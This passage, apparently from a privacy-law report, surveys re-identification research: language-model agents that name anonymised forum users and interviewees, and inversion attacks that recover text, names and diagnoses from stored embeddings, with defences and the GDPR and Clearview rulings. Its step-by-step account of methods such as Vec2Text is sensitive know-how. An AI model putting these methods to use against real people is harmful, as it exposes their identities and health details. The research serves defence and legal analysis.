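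Rocher and colleagues replied by calculating how likely such a match is to be right. They fitted a statistical model to a sample to capture how common each attribute is and how attributes go together, then used it to estimate how likely a given record is to be unique in the full population. They had the full populations, so they could check the estimates. When they fitted the model to a 1 per cent sample of US census data, about 5 per cent of the records with an estimated likelihood above 95 per cent were in fact shared with someone else. People in a dataset therefore have little deniability if their records are detailed enough, even when the dataset leaves out most of the population.

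Rocher and colleagues' best-known result is that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98 per cent of Americans. They computed the figure on the population of Massachusetts, and a searcher would have to know all 15 attributes. Their results also support the sceptics on the most famous case in the field. They estimate with the same model that Sweeney's match of Governor Weld had a 77 per cent chance of being correct on the three facts she used. The chance would have been 99.8 per cent if the record had also shown that he had five children.

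#### How accuracy falls as the crowd grows

It is easier to recognise someone among five photographs than among a million, so a success rate means little without the number of candidates. In *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025), the same researchers set out to predict how fast accuracy falls. They define correctness, κ, as the share of people whom a technique matches to the right record. For exact matching on known attributes:

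κ = (1/n) × Σ 1/sᵢ

Here n is the number of records and sᵢ is the number of records that look the same as record i, including record i. If four records look alike, a guess at which one belongs to a particular person has a 25 per cent chance of being right.

From this they derived a curve with two adjustable numbers that anyone can fit to small tests and extend to larger crowds. A technique that is 99 per cent correct among 100 people and 80 per cent correct among 1,000 should be about 21 per cent correct among 10,000. They checked the curve against 476 measured curves for techniques including face recognition, writing style and phone location. Its predictions for a crowd ten times larger were typically off by about 5 percentage points. Straight-line extensions and rules of thumb based on counting bits did much worse. Some location and image techniques still work in very large populations,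 but identifying people by their writing style or the apps on their phones has not scaled well.

### Language models and free text

Until recently, these attacks needed either data in tidy tables or hours of work by a skilled investigator. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave the Netflix task to a general-purpose language-model agent (a model that can use tools and plan its own steps). They used pools of 1,000 users and deliberately distorted the ratings and dates. The agent reproduced the specialised attack, most notably when it had very few ratings.

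Free text is a bigger change because most of what people reveal about themselves is in that form. The results are measured by precision, the share of the attacker's answers that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly names. An attacker who answers only when very sure gets higher precision but lower recall.

Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names and links and gave a summary of each user's posts to an agent with web search. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct name cost roughly $1.50 to $6.

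They also built a system that worked without the open web. Its task was to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. The system made a shortlist by comparing embeddings of profile summaries, much as the clinic's search finds similar letters. Language models then selected a candidate or returned no match.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
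|---|---|---|
| Adapted version of the Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Embedding search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Embedding search, then language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Recall at 90 per cent precision fell only from 68 to 55 per cent as the pool grew from 1,000 to 89,000 accounts. Lermen and colleagues estimate that it would be about 45 per cent with a million accounts. This estimate deserves little weight because they extended the trend as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, one of the shortcuts that Rocher and colleagues found unreliable in 2025. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that the measured results are also biased, because people who openly link their accounts probably took less care than most to stay anonymous.

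People are much easier to re-identify when they have written more. In a separate test on film discussions by 9,781 Reddit users, the system tried to link each person's posts in one forum to their posts in others. At 90 per cent precision, it found 3 per cent of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

#### The newest tests

The AI company Anthropic has published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on interviews with 33 of the scientists in the set and judged that it had named nine correctly and two wrongly. They could not be certain, because nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the real names.

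Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tried to get round this problem in October. They had a language model write 822 interviews in the same style, each based on web pages about a real person who had answered questions publicly on Reddit. The five best of their 15 set-ups included the right name among their answers for 47 to 48 per cent of the interviews, averaging between 41 seconds and about four minutes per interview. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had marked as highly confident, the share that were correct rose from 18 to 45 per cent to 89 to 97 per cent across the six strongest set-ups. An attacker can therefore discard most of the wrong answers without checking any of them.

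The attack still worked without web search. Three models with published weights named 15 to 28 per cent of the people from what they had learned in training.

These rates would be misleading as estimates for the general public, because taking the interviews from web pages ensured that much of what could identify the subjects was online. Results also varied by profession. Averaged over the set-ups, 51 per cent of professors were identified confidently and correctly, but only 6 per cent of actors, whose credits overlap with those of many colleagues. Wen and Li also searched for the participants in all 1,250 real interviews and found 43 matches (3.4 per cent) that were consistent over repeated runs, though they again had no list of names to check against.

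Removing names is a weak defence. Wen and Li automatically masked names in 143 interviews where at least one model had already identified the interviewee. In 85 per cent of them, at least one model still could, usually from an ordinary phrase about a role, a project and a period of time. More thorough rewriting works better. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) started with 53 real interviews that an agent had matched to someone. After automatic masking, agents still identified the interviewee in 26 to 40 of them, depending on the model. After a language model rewrote the revealing passages, that fell to between none and seven, and the text kept roughly three-quarters of the information that the researchers wanted to preserve.

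### A large test with few hits

The main evidence on the other side is from November 2026. Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, Google's parent company Alphabet must share search data with competitors, and the European Commission has prescribed how to anonymise it. Alphabet must leave out searches that contain rare names or numbers, break each user's history into fragments of at most three records, and group the fragments so that at least 1,000 signed-in users share the same day, language, area and device type.

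d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset*, tried to find named people in this data. They gathered public information about 98,501 people, many of them conference speakers, and looked for searches that those people might have made while travelling. They proposed a match for 1,972 people. Alphabet, which paid for the study, checked the matches and confirmed 93. That is 0.094 per cent of the people they looked for, and 5.7 per cent of the proposed matches that Alphabet could settle.

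The work took 283 hours, which is about ten seconds for each person targeted, or about three hours and €105 of labour for each confirmed match. d'Entremont and colleagues say this would not deter anyone. They also summarise an earlier test on UK survey data, in which researchers spent around three hours searching the web for each target.

The attack was cheap but unreliable, partly because each fragment holds so little. The proportion of targets who can be found at all probably matters as well. Lermen and colleagues express its effect on precision in a formula:

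precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

π is the share of targets who have a record to find. T is the chance of a correct answer for such a person, M the chance of a wrong one, and F the chance that the attacker names a record for someone who has none. Take T = 50 per cent, M = 5 per cent and F = 1 per cent. If everyone has a record, precision is 91 per cent. If one target in 100 does, it drops to 32 per cent, although the attacker is no less skilful. Most conference speakers probably typed nothing that week that both survived the anonymisation and pointed to them.

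d'Entremont and colleagues conclude that the risk of naming a searcher is insignificant, because 0.094 per cent is below the 0.47 per cent they had set as a limit. They derived that limit from other standards and from assumptions about how well contracts and security would deter recipients. An average over 98,501 people also can't show that the risk is insignificant for each of them, which is what the EDPB asks. And for ethical reasons nobody on the team looked for friends or relatives. In a test of the UK's 2021 census outputs, 59 of the 81 identifications that participants claimed concerned people they knew. About half of all the claims were right, and each typically took 5 to 30 minutes.

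*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low success rate may also reflect a weak attack. The search test is stronger evidence than most because it was large and Alphabet could check the answers. But it shows little about how well someone could re-identify people if they already had other data on them, as a rival search company with its own logs might.

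### What cheap identification does to the legal test

The EDPB observes in its draft guidelines that most known techniques now need few resources and run in a reasonable time on ordinary computers, so time and cost "would not generally be prohibitive". It expects AI, especially agents, to reduce both further. Cost may still be an obstacle where the missing information is scattered or hard to find, but the EDPB thinks AI may shorten that search too, at least among public sources, and so lead to "significant increases in the means reasonably likely to be used".

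The experiments support this for free text about people whose work is publicly documented. The CJEU did not consider it a disproportionate effort to search 70 project descriptions to identify the Greek scientist, and an agent could now do that for a few dollars. An organisation that releases such text can no longer argue that nobody would make the effort. A name may also be worth far more than a few dollars to an insurer or an advertiser, and the EDPB considers that value when it assesses the effort.

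A cheaper search still does not give anyone access to medical records held elsewhere, so a stranger who knows only the teacher's age, job and diagnosis is hardly better off than before. A guess is also not enough if nobody can tell whether it is right. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salaries of a large workforce, gets one right and cannot tell which, and it does not count that as an effective technique. The search data comes close to this example, since an intruder without Alphabet's help would have had about 20 wrong or unproven matches for every correct one. In the interview tests, by contrast, the models' own confidence ratings separated most of the right answers from the wrong ones.

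A low average re-identification rate does not help much if some matches are reliable. If even a few of the 43 matches among Anthropic's interviews are correct, and an attacker can tell which, then on the EDPB's view the whole collection contains personal data, however safe the other participants are. The same would apply to the clinic if it published its letters with only the names masked and one patient had mentioned an unusual job or a book she had written. Whether it applies to the vectors depends on whether someone could recover such details from them.

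## What can be recovered from an embedding

An embedding vector can hold far more information than a short text contains. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂(50,000) ≈ 15.6 bits, so 32 tokens, about one long sentence, take roughly 500 bits. A vector of 768 numbers at 16 bits each holds 12,288 bits, nearly 25 times as many. Real sentences take even fewer bits, because each word is partly predictable from the ones before it.

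An embedding can be large enough to hold a text without containing it. A program that counted the words in a letter and filled the other 767 places with zeros would produce a vector of the same size that revealed almost nothing about the letter. Capacity is also limited, since 12,288 bits are too few to give every possible text of more than about 790 tokens its own vector. But a real letter of that length is predictable enough to need far fewer bits, so this limit alone does not rule out recovering it. Only experiments can show how much of a text an encoder keeps.

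### Guess, re-embed, correct

The experiments on text go back to *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020), in which Song and Raghunathan recovered 50 to 70 per cent of a sentence's words from its embedding, but not their order. For the clinic's letter, even an unordered list containing "teacher" and "epilepsy" would be a problem.

Three years later, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, went after the whole text in the right order. They treated embedding inversion as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the stolen one:

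x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the stolen vector and φ is the encoder. Nobody can try every candidate, since there are about 10¹⁵⁰ sequences of 32 tokens. Their method, Vec2Text, starts from a guess and improves it:

1. A language model, trained on millions of passages and their embeddings, takes the stolen vector and writes a first guess.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder to get its embedding.
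3. A second model takes the stolen vector, the guess's vector, the difference between the two and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times. A more thorough version keeps several candidates in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

One of their examples is a sentence from Wikipedia about the artist Nabo Gass.

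| Round | Date of birth | Birthplace | Description | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third round gets every fact right and lacks only a comma, which the fourth restores. A high similarity score doesn't guarantee correct facts, since the second round scores 0.99 with the wrong day and the wrong town. But once the similarity reaches 1, the attacker can be practically certain of having the original text. Unlike the guessed salaries in the EDPB's example, the recovered text can be checked against the embedding itself, at least when inversion succeeds completely.

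On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR, an openly available encoder, Vec2Text's first guess was never exactly right. After 50 rounds with several candidates per round, it had recovered 92 per cent of the passages word for word. Most of this accuracy depends on re-embedding the guesses. With a single candidate per round, the full method recovered 52 per cent of passages exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that never re-embedded its guesses recovered 4 per cent.

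Morris and colleagues also attacked hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of patient records. Its publishers had removed the real names and other researchers had inserted invented ones, so the experiment exposed no actual patient. The notes were cut to 32 tokens, and each contained at least one name. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of the full names and 26 per cent of the notes in their entirety. Some of the misses were close, such as "Rhona Arpson" for "Rhona Arntson". Vec2Text did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". The clinic's letters probably give the patient's name near the top, so the vector for a letter's first chunk may well carry the most risk.

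### Longer texts and unfamiliar ones

The 92 per cent is the best result, obtained under the best conditions. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 encoder, Vec2Text exactly recovered 61 per cent of texts at 32 tokens and 8 per cent at about 81. The longer reconstructions still contained most of the right words. BLEU, a common score for reconstructions, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences two texts share. On collections it had not seen in training, Vec2Text scored 95.5 for questions averaging 16 tokens and 14.5 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. Morris and colleagues tested nothing longer, although people often embed much longer texts.

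Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the published models and confirmed the main result, recovering 94 per cent of texts exactly in the same setting. In other settings, their results were mostly weaker. For biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, they got a BLEU score of 8.6, compared with 22.8 originally. They suspect that the original team used different versions of the model for some tests, and samples as small as 90 texts.

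They also found that an inversion model works best on texts of the length it was trained for. The published model for OpenAI's encoder handles up to 128 tokens and recovered only 4.8 per cent of 32-token texts. The 61 per cent figure came from a separate 32-token model that the original team never released. An attacker could get around this by training models for several lengths, running them all and keeping the text whose embedding came closest to the stolen vector. Training the slowest of the original models took about two days on four graphics processors, and at 2023 prices OpenAI would have charged about $35 to embed five million passages.

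An embedding can also preserve strings that have no meaning. Seputis and Langerak embedded leaked passwords and recovered 36 per cent of the easy ones, 22 per cent of the medium and 4 per cent of the hard with the model for OpenAI's encoder. They recovered none with the model for GTR. Some patient numbers and telephone numbers might also be recoverable, but they did not test this.

Text can still be recovered from the embeddings of newer commercial encoders. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on encoders from OpenAI and Mistral and tested it in November on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed only five rounds of correction and one candidate per round.

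| Encoder | General instructions, exact recovery | Health-related instructions, exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| GTR | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |

The health column is based on chatbot prompts, many of them formulaic ("What are the symptoms of..."), and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying its figure to clinical notes. They also trained each model only once. But the test does show that a modest version of a three-year-old attack still recovers a good share of short texts exactly.

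How much can be recovered from the clinic's embeddings depends a lot on the size of its chunks. Published methods probably can't recover a two-page letter word for word from a single vector. But if the clinic splits its letters into sentences to make the search more precise, each chunk is short enough for exact recovery to work.

### What the attacker needs

Vec2Text requires an attacker who can run the encoder freely and has trained a model for it. That is realistic when the encoder is public or anyone can pay to use it. Research since 2023 has removed these requirements one after another, usually with some loss of accuracy.

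#### No special training

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that removes the need for a separate model for each encoder. An ordinary language model repeatedly proposes the next word, and the attacker keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the target. The attacker first prompts the language model with "tell me a story", then later gives it the best result so far and asks for similar sentences. Another model, trained only once for all encoders, can then refine the candidates.

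ZSinvert's output is rough. One email said that its author was printing something for St. Lucie County and was excited about a picture making money. ZSinvert reconstructed it as a garbled sentence that mentioned St. Lucie, printing, the picture and the money. Such a reconstruction took about 30 seconds on one graphics processor. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 judged 82 to 92 per cent of reconstructed emails, depending on the encoder, to leak information about the original. That is a low bar, because any information at all counted. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes *Zero2Text*, a 2026 method that also needs no training in advance but still requires the attacker to be able to query the encoder.

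#### A few leaked examples

Sometimes an attacker cannot query the encoder but has a few vectors together with their original texts. A patient who has her own letter and finds its vector in a leaked database has one such pair. Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, train a text generator on an encoder of their own, using public text. They then look for a matrix W that turns the victim's vectors vᵢ into their own encoder's vectors aᵢ for the same texts, by minimising:

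Σ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

The attacker fits W by ordinary least squares in a single step, then multiplies every other stolen vector by W and feeds the result to the generator.

With 1,000 pairs, the reconstructions from OpenAI's ada-002 scored 41 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Vec2Text, trained on the same number of pairs, stayed below 20. The evidence that a single pair is enough for a partly successful attack is much weaker, because one pair gave a score of about 10 and random vectors gave 7. A language model writes plausible sentences whatever it receives, so some overlap occurs even when the vector contains no information about the text. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) makes the same kind of check by comparing its attack with plain language models that see only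 the first token.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the attack recovered details such as organisation names, places and dates. On OpenAI's encoder, it scored 22 out of 100 overall and 14 for dates. Because these are the details that identify people, an attack at this level reveals a text's subject matter more often than the identity of the people in it.

#### Nothing but the vectors

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced vec2vec, a method that needs neither the pairs nor the encoder. It relies on the idea that different encoders arrange texts in much the same pattern, even though the numbers look unrelated. If letters about epilepsy lie near letters about fainting in one encoder's space, they probably do in another's, and with enough points one can line up the two patterns.

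A neural network translates vectors from the unknown encoder's space into the space of an encoder that the attacker can run. It is trained so that a second network cannot distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and the similarities between vectors stay the same. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) later aligned the spaces using only linear transformations.

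On Wikipedia-based text, Jha and colleagues found that, of 8,192 candidates, the translated vector was closest to the right one in 82 to 100 per cent of cases for the text encoders they compared. On medical records, the figure ranged from 1 to 60 per cent when the two encoders came from different model families. When they fed translated vectors of 50 corporate emails into an inversion method, GPT-4o classified up to 80 per cent of the outputs as revealing something about the email.

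The method needs a lot of vectors. For one pair of encoders, the translation found the right match 92 per cent of the time after training on a million vectors from the unknown encoder, 81 per cent with 50,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. A small clinic's database might hold too few vectors. The medical test also differed from a real theft, because Jha and colleagues trained the translator on Wikipedia-based vectors from both encoders before applying it to medical records. A thief who had stolen only a clinic's vectors would have to train on those, and letters about patients form a different pattern from encyclopedia articles.

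Attackers will seldom need to go this far. Morris and colleagues point out that organisations tend to use the same few encoders. The length of a vector narrows the choice (768 numbers for GTR, 1,536 for OpenAI's smaller model), and an attacker can test each remaining candidate with a single known pair of text and vector.

#### The model's internal states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that a language model that reads from left to right almost surely computes a different final vector for every different prompt, so the vector in principle determines the prompt. Roughly, the proof treats the distance between any two prompts' final vectors as a smooth (strictly, real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability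 of landing in. Some weights give the two prompts different vectors, so the distance isn't zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent never moves them into the set where the distance is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts on real models and found no two with the same vector.

The SIPIT algorithm recovers prompts exactly. It works through the prompt token by token, trying possible next tokens until the state the model computes matches the observed one. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in 28 seconds on average.

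SIPIT needs the model's internal state at every token, which is 20 vectors for a 20-token prompt, whereas a database of embeddings holds one vector for a whole passage. Nikolaou and colleagues say that the last vector alone is enough in principle but leave an efficient method to future work. Their proof also assumes the numbers are exact, and it does not cover encoders that read in both directions, as many do. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that models are invertible only for restricted inputs such as ordinary language, because their components can map different arbitrary inputs to the same output. The SIPIT result matters most for services that store internal states to speed up a chatbot's replies, because anyone with a copy of the model can recover the user's text from those states.

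| Method | What the attacker must have | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text (Morris and colleagues) | One vector, free use of the encoder, a model trained for it | Exact text if short |
| ZSinvert (Zhang and colleagues) | One vector, free use of the encoder | Subject and many of the words |
| ALGEN (Chen and colleagues) | Vectors, up to 1,000 of them with their texts | Partial text, few names or dates |
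| vec2vec (Jha and colleagues) | Tens of thousands of vectors, knowledge of the language | Topics, some diagnoses, fragments |
| SIPIT (Nikolaou and colleagues) | A copy of the model and its state at every token | Exact text |

### Learning a fact without the text

An attacker who has the clinic's stolen vectors and the encoder can search for letters about epilepsy without the text of the letters. The attacker embeds the word "epilepsy" and looks for the vectors closest to it, as the clinic's own search does for its doctors. The same method works for any query the clinic's staff can run, except that the results show codes instead of names.

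Jha and colleagues measured this kind of attribute inference on 8,192 patient records labelled with 2,673 disease descriptions. They compared each record's vector with the vectors of all the descriptions and took the ten closest. When the same encoder had produced both, at least one of the ten was correct for 76 to 100 per cent of the records. When they translated the vectors from an unknown encoder of a different family, the figure was 9 to 36 per cent, compared with 3 to 20 per cent without translation. The test is lenient because it allows ten guesses and a record may list several diseases, but the method takes almost no effort when the encoder is known.

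A longer query can combine facts. The teacher's colleague could embed "34-year-old teacher starting treatment for epilepsy" and look at the closest vectors. The search always returns something, so a match proves little by itself. But if one vector is much closer than the others, the colleague can vary the query and see which changes raise the similarity.

A vector can also reveal things unrelated to what the text is about, such as who wrote it. Song and Raghunathan trained a classifier to identify who wrote a sentence from its embedding. With 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author and hundreds of possible authors, one type of encoder gave results 1.5 to 3 times as good as earlier methods of analysing writing style. The clinic's vectors might therefore show which doctor wrote a letter, even though nobody chose the encoder for that purpose.

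### Faces

Faces can also be reconstructed from face templates, the embeddings that face recognition systems store. Morris and colleagues cite Vec2Face, a 2020 method by Duong and colleagues that reconstructs faces from the output of a recognition system whose workings the attacker can't see. The encoder discards most of the lighting and pose, so a reconstruction will differ from the original photograph in those details, but it can still show a recognisable person.

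An attacker often does not need to reconstruct a face to identify someone. Anyone who has the encoder and a photograph of a suspected person can embed the photograph and look for a match among the templates. A reconstructed picture is useful when the attacker has no suspect, since people can look at it and other recognition systems can search with it.

### Defences and their cost to search

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to every entry of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this with GTR and measured search quality by NDCG@10, which is 1 when the ten best results are in ideal order. Zhang and colleagues later tried ZSinvert on the same encoder at the same noise levels, but with different texts. Their F1 score measures how much the words of the recovered text overlap with those of the original, from 0 to 100.

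| Noise per entry (standard deviation) | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2Text (BLEU) | ZSinvert (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 | 52.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 | 53.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 32.2 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to each entry of an embedding ruins Vec2Text's reconstruction and lowers search quality by about 2 per cent, but it barely affects ZSinvert. Vec2Text relies on fine differences between vectors, which the noise swamps. ZSinvert looks for any text whose embedding is in roughly the right place, and search also needs embeddings to stay roughly in place. Raising the noise to 0.1 destroys both that rough position and the search, because noise of that size on each of 768 entries adds up to a random vector of length 0.1 × √768 ≈ 2.8, nearly three times the length of the embedding itself.

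Rounding has a similar effect and is easier to set up. Seputis and Langerak reduced each number to 8 bits. Averaged over their five collections, Vec2Text's BLEU score fell from 51 to 21, while search quality only fell from 0.368 to 0.366. But 768 numbers of 8 bits still hold 6,144 bits, about twelve times what a 32-token text needs. The inversion models in this test had not been trained on rounded vectors, and an attacker who trained one on them would probably recover more of the text.

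Another approach multiplies all vectors by a secret matrix. If the matrix only rotates them, every angle stays the same and search works as well as before, but an attacker can no longer compare a guess directly with the stolen vector. However, the attacker may be able to learn the matrix. Chen and colleagues tested a similar secret linear transformation against ALGEN. For one encoder, the ROUGE-L score fell only from 42.9 to 39.4, because least squares found a matrix that undid the secret one and translated the vectors in the same step. They measured the effect on accuracy in a classification task, not in search. Accuracy stayed at 63 per cent for that encoder but fell from 74.5 to 64.5 per cent for OpenAI's. A secret rotation would probably not stop vec2vec either, since that attack starts from vectors in an unknown space.

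*Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes a variant that multiplies the vectors by a secret scaling factor. If the factor is a single number, it changes a vector's length but not its direction, so an attacker can cancel it by rescaling every vector to length 1.

In tests by Chen and colleagues on a collection of short sentences, ALGEN recovered nothing once they added noise in amounts set by local differential privacy, a mathematical privacy guarantee. It scored between 11 and 13, and random vectors scored 12.4. Chen and colleagues nonetheless conclude that none of the defences they tried is adequate, objecting that ALGEN's score against this one is still more than a quarter of the undefended score. With the least noise they tried, classification accuracy remained close to that of unprotected vectors. They did not measure search quality, and a stronger attack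 might do better, as ZSinvert did against ordinary noise.

An organisation can also change the encoder. Song and Raghunathan trained encoders to do their normal task while resisting a simulated attacker. This reduced the success of inversion by 30 per cent and of attribute inference by 80 per cent, with what they call a minor loss of usefulness. But an organisation that rents its encoder from OpenAI or Mistral can't retrain it.

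Encryption avoids the trade-off between accuracy and secrecy, but it makes the vectors harder to search. Ordinary encryption protects them if a disk is stolen, but the database company has to decrypt them to search them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and Morris and colleagues mention a 2022 proposal to compare text embeddings in this way. The similarities should be almost the same as on plain vectors, so the main drawback is the extra computing time. A large database needs a lot of it, because the server can't read the similarities and so can't use them to choose which of the index's links to follow. Most operators therefore store vectors that the database company can read, and Zhang and colleagues advise them to choose a company they would trust with the documents themselves.

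## When an embedding is personal data

European data protection authorities already treat face embeddings as especially protected personal data, but they have said much less about text embeddings. Faces are therefore a good place to start, although developers don't design text encoders to tell people apart.

### Face and voice templates

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. The template that a face encoder computes from a photograph fits this definition closely, as does the template that a voice encoder computes to recognise a speaker. The photograph itself is not automatically biometric data. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify people uniquely, unless an exemption such as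 explicit consent applies.

One test of this law involves the US company Clearview AI, whose software copies photographs from public websites, computes a vector for each face and lets police and security agencies search the vectors using their own photographs. The UK's Information Commissioner fined the company £7.5 million in 2022. The Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025) describes how the system works. Clearview had more than 20 billion images by October 2022. It keeps the vectors in one database, the web addresses and profile names in a second, and the photographs in a third. A search returns up to 120 similar faces with links to their sources, and the client decides whether any of them is the right person.

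The First-tier Tribunal, which heard the case first, accepted that nobody could put Clearview's vectors into another system and get a picture of the face. It still classed them as biometric data under Article 4(14), to which Article 9 would apply. It did not separately explain why the missing picture made no difference, but the reason follows from the definition, since a template can identify someone through a match alone. The classification would therefore stand even if Clearview's vectors could be turned back into faces. That possibility remains because the tribunal relied on evidence from Clearview's own general counsel, and researchers have reconstructed faces from other systems' templates. The classification is a weak precedent, though, because the parties were arguing about whether the law applied to an American company, not about how to classify vectors.

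The First-tier Tribunal also thought that computing and sorting the vectors did not amount to monitoring anyone's behaviour, because it was "an automated, mathematical exercise". In October 2025 the Upper Tribunal overruled it on this point, holding that Clearview monitors people when it gathers, sorts and stores information about them for later searches, even if no human ever looks at the result. Clearview had objected that it sorts by face, not by behaviour, but the judges replied that anyone who wants to monitor people's behaviour would organise the files by person. They sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself.

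Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal began a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026 and had not published a judgment by early December 2026. Rijo reports in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026) that all three grounds concern how far the law extends to a foreign company and its foreign clients. A win for Clearview on those grounds would not change how its vectors are classified.

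Authorities in the EU have addressed the template more directly. In January 2021 the Hamburg authority moved to make Clearview delete the numerical value it had computed from the face of one complainant, Matthias Marx, but not his photographs. The authority evidently regarded the number as personal data in its own right. France, Italy and Greece each fined the company €20 million in 2022. The French authority found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting and using biometric data, and the Italian authority also found a breach of Article 9. The Dutch authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024 and likened the codes computed from faces to fingerprints.

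Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 can protect embeddings too. It lists the identifiers it protects, including voiceprints and scans of "face geometry", and excludes photographs. It also covers information derived from an identifier and used to identify someone, however a company converts or stores it. In *Rivera v Google* (2017), Google argued that the exclusion for photographs also applied to templates computed from them. A federal court disagreed and let the case continue.

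*Zellmer v Meta* (2024) reached the opposite result on different facts. Facebook computed a "face signature" for each face in an uploaded photograph, including faces of people without accounts, and compared it with its users' templates. The evidence was that these signatures could not identify a non-user and that Facebook discarded them almost immediately. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the Illinois law did not cover the signatures. So whether the Illinois law covers a vector also depends on what someone can do with it.

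Clearview's disputes in Illinois have largely led to settlements. In a 2022 settlement, it agreed to stop computing vectors from images whose metadata linked them to the state. A federal appeals court has since vacated another settlement, with people who said Clearview had misused their public photographs. Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift* reports that the court did so because a representative of the nationwide class should have signalled agreement first. The decision leaves the legal status of templates unchanged.

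### The comparison with hashes

Organisations that store vectors without the underlying text sometimes compare them to hashes. A hash function turns any input into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and there is no practical way to calculate the input from the string. Embeddings also have a fixed length, and an encoder does not convert them back into text.

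Even if vectors were like hashes, that would not make them anonymous, because hashes often aren't anonymous either. A ten-digit patient number has 10 billion possible values, and a modern graphics processor can compute billions of common hashes per second, so an attacker can try them all in seconds. Two companies that hash the same email address also get the same string, which lets them link their records without reversing the hash. In 2014 the EU's data protection authorities classed hashing as a form of pseudonymisation. The EDPB now considers a dataset clearly personal if someone could easily reverse engineer its pseudonyms or if the pseudonyms themselves distinguish people. For example, an advertising firm that recognises visitors by their browser settings can identify them just as well when websites send it only a pseudonym computed from those settings.

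In most respects a vector reveals more than a hash. Someone trying to guess the text of a hashed letter has to get every character right and learns nothing from a near miss. With an embedding, the similarity rises as the guess improves, and inversion methods exploit this. Clearview, for example, stores both a hash of each image file and a vector of the face. The hash can show that another file is identical, but saving the same photograph at lower quality changes the hash. The vector can be used to find the same person in a photograph taken at another time and place.

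Hashes protect data better if the operator mixes in a long secret value, because an attacker without the secret can't test guesses. The nearest equivalents for embeddings are a private encoder and a secret rotation of the vectors. But with either one, similar letters still have vectors that are close together, so the distances between vectors preserve some of the information.

### Why reconstruction is not the test

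If an attacker reconstructs the opening of the teacher's letter from a vector, including her name, age and diagnosis, that shows the vector carried information about an identifiable person. But exact reconstruction is sufficient only when the text itself is personal data. Recovering the chunk "take one tablet twice a day with food" word for word does not identify anyone.

Nor is reconstruction necessary. The EDPB proposes three criteria for testing whether data are anonymous, and none of them requires anyone to recover the original:

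- No Record Isolation: the data contain no combination of values that is unique to one person.
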